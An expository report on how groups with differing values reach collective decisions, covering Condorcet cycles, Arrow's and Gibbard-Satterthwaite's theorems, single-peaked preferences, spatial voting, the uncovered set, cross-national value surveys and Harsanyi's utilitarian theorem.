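# How groups with widely different values decide: compromise, deadlock and the methods for combining preferences

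## What can happen when people who want different things must choose together?

Collective decision-making is when several people choose one course of action for all of them. Parliaments, juries and families do it, as do states negotiating a treaty. It is easy when the members agree. When they disagree, the same wishes can lead to very different results depending on the procedure that turns them into a decision.

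The formal study of such procedures, social choice theory, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the modern discipline to the twentieth-century work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Political scientists have since developed a theory of vetoes, which deals with people who can block a change. Economists have a theory of bargaining, and researchers on deliberation study how discussion affects opinions before a vote. AI developers have met the problem more recently, because they train their models on the judgments of many people who disagree.

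### Five neighbours and a vacant plot

Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Emil own a vacant plot of land behind their houses. They could turn it into a garden, a playground or a car park, and if they fail to agree it stays vacant. Ana, Ben and Carla want the garden most and the playground second, and they would rather leave the plot vacant than see cars on it. Dev and Emil want the car park most and the playground second, and they would rather leave the plot vacant than look after a garden.

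A preference profile lists every member's ranking of the options. A decision rule, or aggregation rule, assigns an outcome to every possible profile, so the neighbours can adopt a rule before they know one another's preferences. The status quo is what stays in force if the group makes no decision, here the vacant plot. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. The playground is the only Pareto improvement available to the neighbours. All five prefer it to the vacant plot, whereas the garden would make Dev and Emil worse off and the car park would make the other three worse off.

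If the neighbours decide by majority, the garden beats every other option by three votes to two, so one side wins and Dev and Emil get the outcome they like least. If all five must consent, the garden and the car park both fail, and only the playground can pass. Building it would be a compromise, an outcome that is no side's first choice but that every main side prefers to the status quo or to continued conflict. But Ana may hold out for the garden in the hope that Dev will tire first, while Dev does the same for his car park. The result is then gridlock, in which the plot stays vacant although everyone would rather have the playground.

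A fourth outcome, the majority cycle, needs a different profile. In the second profile below, all five people prefer any use of the land to none, and Carla, Dev and Emil rank the three uses differently than before.

| Neighbour | First profile (best to worst) | Second profile (best to worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | garden, playground, vacant, car park | garden, playground, car park, vacant |
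| Carla | garden, playground, vacant, car park | playground, car park, garden, vacant |
| Dev, Emil | car park, playground, vacant, garden | car park, garden, playground, vacant |

In the second profile, the garden beats the playground by four votes to one, the playground beats the car park by three to two, and the car park beats the garden by three to two. Whatever the neighbours pick, a majority prefers something else. Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the neighbours keep reopening the question until they lose interest, this cycle ends in gridlock too.

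A plot that stays vacant does not prove gridlock, though. If Dev and Emil in the first profile hated noise so much that they ranked the playground below vacancy, no Pareto improvement would remain. The plot would stay vacant because no alternative suited all five neighbours, and anyone who believes that all five should have to agree would see no failure. Someone who believes that three out of five should suffice would object that the unanimity rule blocks a garden that would make three neighbours better off. Both uses of "gridlock" are common, so two people can agree on every fact about a legislature and still disagree about whether it is gridlocked. A rule with a default option is designed to favour that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial as a case where such a bias may be justified.

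### How values can differ

A ranking leaves out important parts of a dispute, such as how far apart people are and how many issues they disagree about. Ana and Dev might differ over whether the plot should hold two cars or four, or whether it should hold any at all. They might disagree about one issue or many, such as who pays, who locks the gate at night and whether dogs may come in. Extra issues give the neighbours more to quarrel over but also more to trade, since Ana can give way on the gate if Dev gives way on the garden.

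Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Carla ranks the garden above the playground whether she longs for a garden or barely cares. Arrow thought it was meaningless to compare how much different people gain or lose. Sen replied that rankings alone provide too little information for good social decisions.

How strongly people want something is different from whether they will trade it away. A neighbour with a strong wish will give it up if offered enough in return. But suppose Ben thinks it morally wrong to pave over living soil. No reserved parking space or sum of money will persuade him, because he isn't weighing what he would gain or lose. *What Kinds of Value Motives*, a cross-cultural study of moral attitudes, describes opinions on moralized issues as among the hardest to discuss, since people see them as objectively grounded and non-negotiable. It cites earlier research in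 which such issues made people less tolerant of those who disagreed and more eager to avoid them. A group with one member like Ben may have less room to compromise than a group whose members disagree much more but will all bargain.

Some disputes that seem to be about values are actually about facts. Dev may oppose the garden because he believes that an old workshop left lead in the soil, while Ana believes the soil is clean. A soil test could end that argument without changing what either of them cares about. Voting also works differently on a factual question, because one answer is correct. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of the five neighbours has a 60% chance of judging the soil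 correctly, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 32%, which is worse than any one of them would do alone. The theorem doesn't help them decide whether a garden is worth more than a car park, which a soil test can't settle either.

People can also use one word for different things. Ana and Dev may both want a "safe" street, but Ana pictures children playing away from traffic, while Dev pictures a well-lit place to leave his car. Such misunderstandings may be rarer between nations than people might guess. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* describes how researchers collected the examples that people in different countries spontaneously gave for abstract values, then asked participants elsewhere to match the examples to the values. The participants could reliably match most of them, and in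 most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them.

### Two camps or an even spread

Two groups can have the same average disagreement even though their preferences are distributed differently. Suppose the plot has room for twelve cars. In one street, the five neighbours ideally want 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 parking spaces. In the next street, three neighbours want 1 space and the other two want 11. In both streets, the preferences of two randomly chosen neighbours differ by six spaces on average.

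The two streets still face quite different decisions. In the first, a proposal for six spaces is one neighbour's favourite and is within three spaces of what two others want. In the second, the same proposal is five spaces away from what each neighbour wants, and the three who form a majority don't need to accept it, because they can vote for one space and leave the other two neighbours ten spaces short. The second street is polarized, meaning that its members form two distant clusters with nobody in between, while the first has wide but even variation.

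### How far human values differ

The largest body of evidence on the question comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in more than a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) combined the survey's results up to 2008 with those of a sister survey in Europe to compare 76 countries. In the average country, two people chosen at random would answer a randomly chosen question differently 53% of the time. The figure ran from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia, a narrow range for such different countries.

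They then split the disagreement into a part between groups and a part within them. Only 7.4% of the world's variation in answers lay between countries. Within countries, only 1.2% lay between ethnic groups. Ethnicity helped predict answers to 43% of the questions, but only weakly, and countries with more ethnic groups did not have more disagreement about values.

The measure behind those percentages can be low even when groups have nothing in common. Desmet and his co-authors give the example of a country with two equal groups, one split evenly between answers *a* and *b* and the other between *c* and *d*. Nobody agrees with anyone from the other group, yet the measure attributes just 33% of the variation to differences between the groups. The economists' main index of overlap, which compares each group's answers with those of the whole population, does not have this flaw, and it ranked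 the countries almost identically. Another weakness is that careless or changeable answers count as disagreement within a country, so some of the 92.6% is probably noise.

Still, studies using other measures have found much the same. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three data sets, the broadest from 67 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about traits such as patience, willingness to take risks, altruism and trust. They found substantial differences between countries and even larger differences among people within each country.

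Nationality still matters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares matched groups of survey respondents that differ in a single characteristic. Changing the country shifted the spread of answers more than changing gender, age, education or income did. Education came closest, but a pair of groups from different countries would still show a larger gap than a pair with different education roughly four times out of five. *DVMap* (2026) found that in some areas of life, religion, income or occupation predicted people's answers considerably better than country did. This is compatible with the first result, which is an average over all questions rather than a finding about particular topics. *DVMap* also reports widely scattered answers within the United States on nearly half of the survey's questions, though its threshold for "widely scattered" is easier to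 meet on a question with ten possible answers than on one with three.

Averages over hundreds of questions also hide the topics on which countries have moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, followed 40 questions across 76 countries from 1981 to 2022 and found that national averages had diverged on 27 of them. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression. Differences between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence came in the earlier decades, and the pace has since slowed. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, as some became more divided and others less.

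Whether people inside a country form two camps is harder to establish. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, approached it by sorting each country's respondents into the two groups that made each group as like-minded as possible. They measured disagreement as the average squared distance between people's answers, and asked how much of it disappears if people deal only with their own group:

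r = (disagreement in the whole population − disagreement within the groups) / disagreement in the whole population

In the most recent survey wave, *r* averaged 41.5%, while divisions by religion gave 13.4%, by political party 9.0%, by ethnicity 3.4% and by gender 1.3%. These usual labels are therefore poor proxies for people's values. But the comparisons don't show that societies consist of two camps, because any population with varied opinions can be divided in two. The street whose neighbours want 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 parking spaces has no camps, yet the best division gives an *r* of 75%, compared with 100% for the polarized street. Across many issues at once, an evenly spread population would score much lower than 75%, so it is hard to tell whether 41.5% indicates two camps.

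In the United States *r* stayed near 40% for four decades, and the main lines of division, religiosity and social capital, were the same in 2017 as in 1981. But differences between Democratic and Republican voters grew from less than 5% of the country's disagreement about values before 2000 to 10% by the mid-2000s and about 15% in the following decade. This suggests that Americans sorted themselves into parties that match existing divisions, without drifting further apart in what they value, at least on the questions in the survey.

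That kind of alignment may matter more than the amount of disagreement. In their 2015 study, Desmet and colleagues also compared their measures with the record of civil wars, controlling for income, geography and earlier conflict. Diversity of values was weakly related to civil war and, if anything, was associated with less of it. Ethnic diversity was also only weakly related. War was more likely where people of different ethnic groups also held different values. This is a correlation across countries, so it cannot show that the overlap causes wars, and a finding about civil war may not apply to a deadlocked committee. But it is a reason to ask of any divided group whether the same people end up on opposite sides each time, as well as how much they disagree.

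## Can any voting rule combine conflicting rankings consistently?

When the neighbours with the second profile vote on the garden, the playground and the car park, each option loses to one of the others by a majority, even though each neighbour ranks the three consistently. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other rule based on rankings also has some serious defect if it must handle every possible pattern of disagreement. How much this matters in practice depends on which patterns actually occur.

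### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet's paradox needs only three voters and three options.

| Voter | Ranking (best to worst) |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A sensible person who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, because sensible preferences are transitive. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

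If the three vote on the options two at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. When A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. When A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B.

The Borda count avoids the circle. It gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, and the point totals always produce a ranking, though options can tie. Here each option gets three points, so they all tie. Arrow's framework reveals a different weakness in the method.

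### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers studied the properties of particular voting methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow, then a graduate student, instead listed properties that a method ought to have and looked for methods that have them all.

Let *R*ᵢ stand for person *i*'s ranking, which may contain ties, and write *x P*ᵢ *y* when person *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y*. A rule *f* turns the list of everyone's rankings into a group ranking *R*. Then *x R y* means that the group ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *x P y* means that it ranks *x* strictly higher. Arrow's five conditions are these:

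| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible preference profile. | *f*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) exists for every list of rankings. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | For all *x*, *y*, *z*: *x R y* or *y R x*; and if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z*. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group. | If *x P*ᵢ *y* for every *i*, then *x P y*. |
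| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of *x* and *y* depends on the members' preferences only through how they order *x* and *y*. | If *R*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ* order *x* and *y* alike for every *i*, then *R* and *R** order *x* and *y* alike. |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case. | There is no person *d* such that *x P*𝒹 *y* implies *x P y* for all *x*, *y* and all profiles. |

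Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

The Borda count fails independence. In the neighbours' first profile, where three people want the garden most and two want the car park most, the playground wins with 10 points, ahead of the garden with 9, the car park with 6 and the vacant plot with 5. Suppose Ana moves the playground from second place to last. The playground drops to 8 points and the garden wins. The group has reversed its order of these two options, even though Ana, Ben and Carla still prefer the garden to the playground and Dev and Emil still prefer the playground to the garden.

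### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts with a set containing everyone and narrows it down to one person. A set of people is decisive if, for any two options, the group ranks one above the other whenever everyone in the set does, whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive.

The first step is to show that a set of people with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the members of a set *G* get their way on *x* over *y* when everyone outside *G* has the opposite preference. Take a third option *w*. Let the members of *G* rank *x* above *y* above *w*, and let the outsiders rank *y* above both *x* and *w*, with those two in any order. The group ranks *x* above *y* because *G* gets its way on that pair, and it ranks *y* above *w* because everyone does. Since its ranking is transitive, it must rank *x* above *w*. By independence, only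 people's preferences between *x* and *w* can affect that result, and the outsiders' preferences between them could be anything. So *G* gets its way on *x* over *w* whatever the outsiders prefer. Repeating the argument with other options shows that *G* is decisive, meaning that it gets its way on every pair.

Next, take a decisive set with at least two members and split it into two parts, *G*₁ and *G*₂. Starr and Moon (2010), in teaching notes for an economics course, give the parts these rankings:

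| People | Ranking (best to worst) |
|---|---|
| *G*₁ | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| *G*₂ | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| Everyone else | *z*, *x*, *y* |

Both parts of the decisive set prefer *y* to *z*, so the group ranks *y* above *z*. If the group also ranks *x* above *z*, it agrees with *G*₁ against everyone else, because only the members of *G*₁ prefer *x* to *z*. By the first step, *G*₁ is then decisive. If the group does not rank *x* above *z*, it must rank *y* above *x*, because it ranks *y* above *z*. Only the members of *G*₂ prefer *y* to *x*, so by the same step *G*₂ is decisive.

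Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, whom Arrow calls a dictator. The three rankings in the table are the ones that produce Condorcet's cycle, except that each is held by a group instead of a single voter.

One response is to drop the demand that a group have a consistent ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality meant for individuals. But relaxing the demand slightly helps less than one might hope. The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions and examined rules under which the group's strict preferences are transitive but its ties need not be. He found that every such rule creates an oligarchy, whose members can decide for the group when they all prefer *x* to *y*. Each member also has a veto, because the group can't rank *y* above *x* if that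 member prefers *x*.

### Lying on the ballot

Under the Borda count, Ana gets her garden by moving the playground to last place, whereas the playground would win if she voted honestly. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that other voting rules also give people a reason to vote dishonestly.

Their theorem concerns rules that name exactly one winner for every possible profile, and under which at least three different options can win in some profile or other. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. In symbols, let *g* be the rule and let *R*₋ᵢ be the rankings of everyone except *i*. Manipulation means that for some profile there is a false ranking *R*ᵢ′ for which

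*g*(*R*ᵢ′, *R*₋ᵢ) *P*ᵢ *g*(*R*ᵢ, *R*₋ᵢ)

so that person *i*, judging by his or her true preferences, likes the result of lying better than the result of honesty.

If several people try it, everyone can lose. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all rank the playground below the vacant plot to help the garden, which then leads with 9 points to the vacant plot's 8. Dev and Emil prefer the vacant plot to the garden, so they also rank it above the playground. The vacant plot now wins with 10 points, even though all five neighbours prefer the playground to it.

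To vote strategically, Ana needs to know a good deal about the other ballots, and in a large electorate she seldom would. Under some rules, calculating how to do it can also be extremely hard, though that does little to prevent it in a group of five. In one common method, officials repeatedly eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer those ballots until a winner emerges. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that American elections under this method have been resistant to strategic voting in practice.

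Not every tactical vote is objectionable. The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defend voters who back a compromise they prefer to the likely winner. Their example is the Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in 2000 to stop George W. Bush. If only Ana lies, Dev and Emil can back a compromise in the same way by ranking the playground first. The playground then beats the garden by 10 points to 9, which restores the option that all five prefer to a vacant plot.

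### Disagreements that cause no cycle

Both theorems concern rules that must work for every possible profile, so a rule fails if it breaks down on even one, however unlikely. Three voters who rank three options without ties can produce 216 profiles, and only 12 of these contain Condorcet's cycle. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew. But real preferences are not random, and even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

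In Condorcet's cycle, each option is one voter's best, another's middle and another's worst. Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that majority cycles cannot occur if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks middle or one that nobody ranks worst. This is a much weaker condition than agreement on a whole ranking. Two hostile camps meet it if the members of each camp share the same ranking, because two rankings can put at most two of any three options last. The larger camp then wins every majority vote, and no cycle occurs.

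Duncan Black published the best-known restriction of this kind, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that each member likes options less the further they lie, on either side, from that member's favourite. Preferences over tax rates are a plausible example. A socialist may want a high rate and a libertarian a low one, but each will like a rate less the further it is from their own ideal.

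The five neighbours who ideally want 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 parking spaces on their street have single-peaked preferences, and the median of their ideal numbers is six. Six would beat eight in a vote because the neighbours who want 0, 3 and 6 all prefer it, since eight is further above their ideal numbers. Six would also beat five, because the neighbours who want 6, 9 and 12 prefer six.

For the general proof, let *m* be the middle favourite when an odd number *n* of voters are lined up by their favourites. For any rival *y* to the right of *m*, every voter whose favourite is *m* or lies to its left reaches *m* before *y* when moving right along the line, and so prefers *m*. There are at least (*n* + 1)/2 such voters, a majority. The mirror-image argument covers rivals to the left, so *m* beats every other option and is the Condorcet winner.

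Black also showed that majority voting then ranks all the options without a cycle. An even number of voters can produce ties, which a chairperson's casting vote could settle.

Choosing the median also removes the incentive to lie. The neighbour who wants 12 spaces could demand 40, and the median would still be six. Asking for fewer than six could only move the result further from 12. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified a family of rules with this property for single-peaked preferences.

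The median can be one side's first choice rather than a compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates single-peakedness with three bears who want hot, warm and cold porridge. They settle on warm, which is a compromise because one bear's preference lies between the other two. In the polarized street, where three neighbours want one parking space and two want eleven, the median is one. Majority voting is stable, consistent and strategy-proof in this case, but it gives the three neighbours exactly what they want and the other two no concession.

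The neighbours whose majority votes cycle among the garden, the playground and the car park cannot arrange the three uses along a single line that fits everyone's rankings. If they could, nobody would rank the middle use last, but each use is some neighbour's last choice. Some theorists hope that discussion can lead such a group to see the options along a common line.

### Two issues at once

Many decisions involve more than one issue, and then the median offers much less protection. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must decide by majority where to put a shared water tap in a large field. Each wants it as close as possible to their own door. The choice has two dimensions because a position has two coordinates. In metres, Ana's door is at (0, 0), Ben's at (60, 0) and Carla's at (0, 60). They start from a central spot and vote on a series of moves.

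| Position of the tap | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Carla | Who votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | (starting point) |
| (39, 39) | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Ben, Carla |
| (39, −38) | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Ana, Ben |
| (97, 21) | 99.2 | 42.5 | 104.5 | Ben, Carla |
| (−96, 21) | 98.3 | 157.4 | 103.6 | Ana, Carla |

Each vote moves the tap less than a metre closer to two neighbours' doors and at least 26 metres farther from the third's. After four votes, the tap is more than twice as far from every door as it was at the start. All three neighbours would now vote to move it back to where it started, which would complete a cycle.

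In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a group whose preferences are based on distance can escape this. In an example with five doors, Ana's is at the centre, Ben's and Dev's are directly opposite each other across it, and Carla's and Emil's are opposite each other on another line through it. Any move away from Ana's door displeases Ana and at least one person in each pair, so at least three of the five vote against it and her door is unbeatable. Political scientists call the set of unbeatable options the core. If her door is slightly off the point where the two lines cross, the core is empty. Such an exact balance is rare when there are several issues, so most of these decisions have no Condorcet winner.

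In 1976, Richard McKelvey studied majority voting among people who each prefer positions closer to their own ideal. He proved that if there is no core, meaning no position that is safe from defeat by a majority, a finite chain of proposals leads from any position to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it by a majority. In 1978, Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences, with some exceptions. A person who controlled the agenda could therefore lead the group to almost any position, if the others voted for whichever proposal they preferred at each step without considering later votes.

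The theorem proves only that a path exists, and members may not follow it. Remote positions are also easy to defeat. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* describes how to measure how far a group is from Plott's balance. A median line is any line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. In a perfectly balanced group, all median lines meet at one point. Otherwise, the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them, called the yolk, has a radius *r* above zero. The bigger *r* is, the more an agenda setter can manipulate the outcome. But the yolk's centre beats every position at least 2*r* away. For the water tap, *r* is about 17.6 metres, so a spot near the middle of the triangle beats anything more than about 35 metres from it. A neighbour who noticed the votes leading far from the middle could bring them back by proposing that spot.

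### How often real elections cycle

Researchers can look for cycles wherever voters have ranked the options, and they have found few in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections.

Smaller and less formal votes seem to produce a Condorcet winner less often. In the same study, only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a broader mix of data, including sports results treated as ballots, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall but in only 37% of its city rankings.

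A Condorcet winner can be missing because two leading options tie, even without a cycle. In another 8% of the elections in that collection, and 28% of the city rankings, some option was unbeaten but tied with a rival. In the remaining elections, about 6% of the whole collection and 35% of the city rankings, every option lost to another. Only these must contain a cycle among the leading options.

Single-peaked preferences may not explain the low figures for cycles, because searches of ranking data have found few strictly single-peaked profiles. Real electorates seem to be orderly enough to avoid most cycles without their preferences fitting on one line.

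The evidence on cycles is also weakest for small groups, which matter most to this report. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) concludes that there is still too little research to know how common cycles are in elections of different sizes, and notes that most existing work concerns large ones. Committee members can keep amending a proposal, as the neighbours did with their tap, whereas voters in a public election choose from a short, fixed list of candidates. Committee members also seldom write down complete rankings for researchers to study.

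### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning people preferences. In 1978 Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked five-member committees to choose a point on a two-dimensional grid by majority vote. Each member had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the final choice came to it. In one series of sessions, Fiorina and Plott balanced the ideal points so that a core existed. In another, they moved one member's ideal point slightly, which eliminated the core.

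The choices in the second series were only slightly more spread out than in the first, and they still gathered near the middle. If the absence of a core led to chaos, they should have scattered. Fiorina and Plott compared their results with 16 theories but could not explain the pattern, and they wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered".

Two years later, the political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed a promising candidate, the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, by Feld, Grofman and colleagues, gives an equivalent description: each member can defeat every rival either directly or by beating another option that beats that rival. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only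 member.

The tap's last position, (−96, 21), lies outside the uncovered set. The starting point is closer to all three doors, so any two neighbours who prefer the last position to some rival also prefer the starting point to that rival. People who think ahead have no reason to propose a covered option, since another option does at least as well against every rival. But the uncovered set may be too large to help predict the outcome. In Condorcet's three-way cycle, no option covers another, so the set includes all three.

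For decades nobody had a practical way to calculate the set for a typical committee. *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2006) calculated it by computer and reanalysed the earlier experiments. More than 90% of the committees' choices fell inside the set. In Fiorina and Plott's series without a core, 12 of 15 choices did, and another was very close.

The same researchers then ran 103 sessions of their own, with groups of 5 or 35. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) concluded that outcomes lay overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) later published the detailed counts, which are more mixed.

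| Sessions | Choices inside the uncovered set | Inside or one grid unit away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 10 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

The perfect score is the weakest evidence, because in that arrangement the uncovered set took up 64% of the Pareto set, the area from which no move would suit everyone, and choices could easily have landed there by chance. In the second five-member arrangement it took up only 18%, yet 61% of choices landed inside, which is far better than chance. In the larger groups, where the experimenters restricted or banned communication, fewer than half did. The uncovered set is a good guide to where committees end up, but they can also choose outcomes outside it.

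Its success may also have little to do with foresight. Central options tend to be fairer, and people may choose them for that reason. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann (2021) varied how fair the available options were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place. The results strongly favoured the fairness explanation. If that is right, these committees were stable partly because their members cared about what the losers got, and groups whose members dislike one another might be less stable.

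Most of these committees made only one decision, whereas Riker, whose argument comes below, worried about groups that keep reopening questions. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees decide repeatedly under two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements. The lack of a core again made no noticeable difference. More surprisingly, groups that had a core drifted away from it.

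Wider disagreement does produce larger swings. In another set of repeated decisions, choices moved three to four times as far from one round to the next when the outer members' ideal points were far apart as when they were close together, with or without a core. But those ideal points were also three to four times as far apart, so the swings grew roughly in proportion to the disagreement.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker because researchers have to estimate what legislators want. Bianco, Kam and colleagues describe a 1974 US Senate bill on federal education funding, where the two main issues were the scope of the funding and the busing of pupils to integrate schools. Democratic leaders, whose party held a majority, introduced a very liberal version. Amendments then made the bill more conservative on race, and it ended inside the estimated uncovered set of the whole Senate but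 outside that of the Democrats alone.

Their other case is Israel, which began electing its prime minister directly in 1996. This let voters choose a prime minister on one ballot and a small party on the other. Before the reform, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner in parliament, so the uncovered set was a single point. Afterwards, small parties gained seats and the set grew. If the estimates are right, the reform made the country harder to govern even though voters' opinions had barely changed. Parliament later restored the old system.

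### Does a majority decision mean anything?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from the theorems that majority outcomes cannot express the will of the people. Reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Where there is a cycle, the winner depends on who controlled the agenda or voted strategically, and an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether that happened. Riker thought that cycles were common and had shaped major events, including those leading to the American Civil War. Losers always have a motive to raise a new issue that splits the majority. He still valued elections as a way to remove bad rulers.

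Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that in each of Riker's historical cases, Riker had misjudged what the people involved wanted, and that the supposed cycle disappeared once this was corrected. Mackie also attacked Arrow's independence condition, under which a group's choice between Bush and Gore can't depend on what voters think of anyone else. That sounds harmless when applied to Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running, but it also excludes what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot and so was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense of the word.

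The ballot data support Mackie's view that cycles are rare, at least in large elections. The results from laboratory committees also count against Riker's expectation that outcomes will swing widely whenever there is no core. Riker's defenders can answer that legislatures use agendas, committees and party discipline to keep cycles from surfacing, and that a high enough voting threshold can rule them out. That would explain the stability, but it would also mean that whoever designed those arrangements partly determined the outcome.

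Riker's point about rival rules holds even without cycles, though in practice the rules often agree. In the 2022 collection of elections, each voting method studied chose the Condorcet winner in at least 88% of the cases that had one. The rules disagree in the neighbours' first profile, even though there is no cycle and nobody has lied. The garden beats every other option by three votes to two, but the Borda count favours the playground. To say which result is right, one has to decide whether it should matter that Dev and Emil put the garden last, and perhaps how much they would mind living next to it.

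## Should a group count how strongly its members care?

Suppose 100 people must choose between two plans, *x* and *y*. Sixty prefer *x* and would each gain one unit of welfare from it. Forty prefer *y* and would each gain three units from it. The majority picks *x*, for a total gain of 60 units, although *y* would bring 120. If the sixty gained three units each and the forty only one, everyone would rank the plans as before, but *x* would bring the larger total. A rule that uses only rankings must pick the same plan in both cases, so it misses the larger total in one of them. AI developers face the same limit when they ask people only which of two answers they prefer.

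The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity in 1956. Casella and Sanchez (2017) explain in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that Dahl thought an intense minority should be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, but saw no realistic way to arrange it, partly because strength of feeling is so hard to observe. A more basic difficulty is to say what a "unit" of welfare is and why anyone should add up units belonging to different people.

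### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up members' utilities. He measured utility with a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed from choices between lotteries. The method assigns a utility of 1 to Ana's favourite use of the plot, the garden, and 0 to her least favourite, the car park. If she is indifferent between the playground for certain and a coin toss between the garden and the car park, the playground has a utility of ½ for her. Suppose the playground also has a utility of ½ for Dev, who wants the car park most and the garden least.

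Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences obey expected utility theory, so each ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability.
- The group's preferences obey it too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, the group does as well. This is a strong form of the Pareto principle.

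It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with every weight above zero:

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

To see why, suppose Ana and Dev form a group of two. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and the playground, so the group must be indifferent too. Under expected utility theory, the group values the toss exactly halfway between the garden and the car park, so it must value the playground at that halfway point too.

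The general proof extends this reasoning to all lotteries. Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility depends only on theirs, and some function *F* turns the list of their utilities into the group's. A lottery that gives one option with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p* averages everyone's utilities in those proportions, including the group's. So for any two lists of utilities *u* and *v*,

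*F*(*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*) = *pF*(*u*) + (1 − *p*)*F*(*v*)

Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, has this property.

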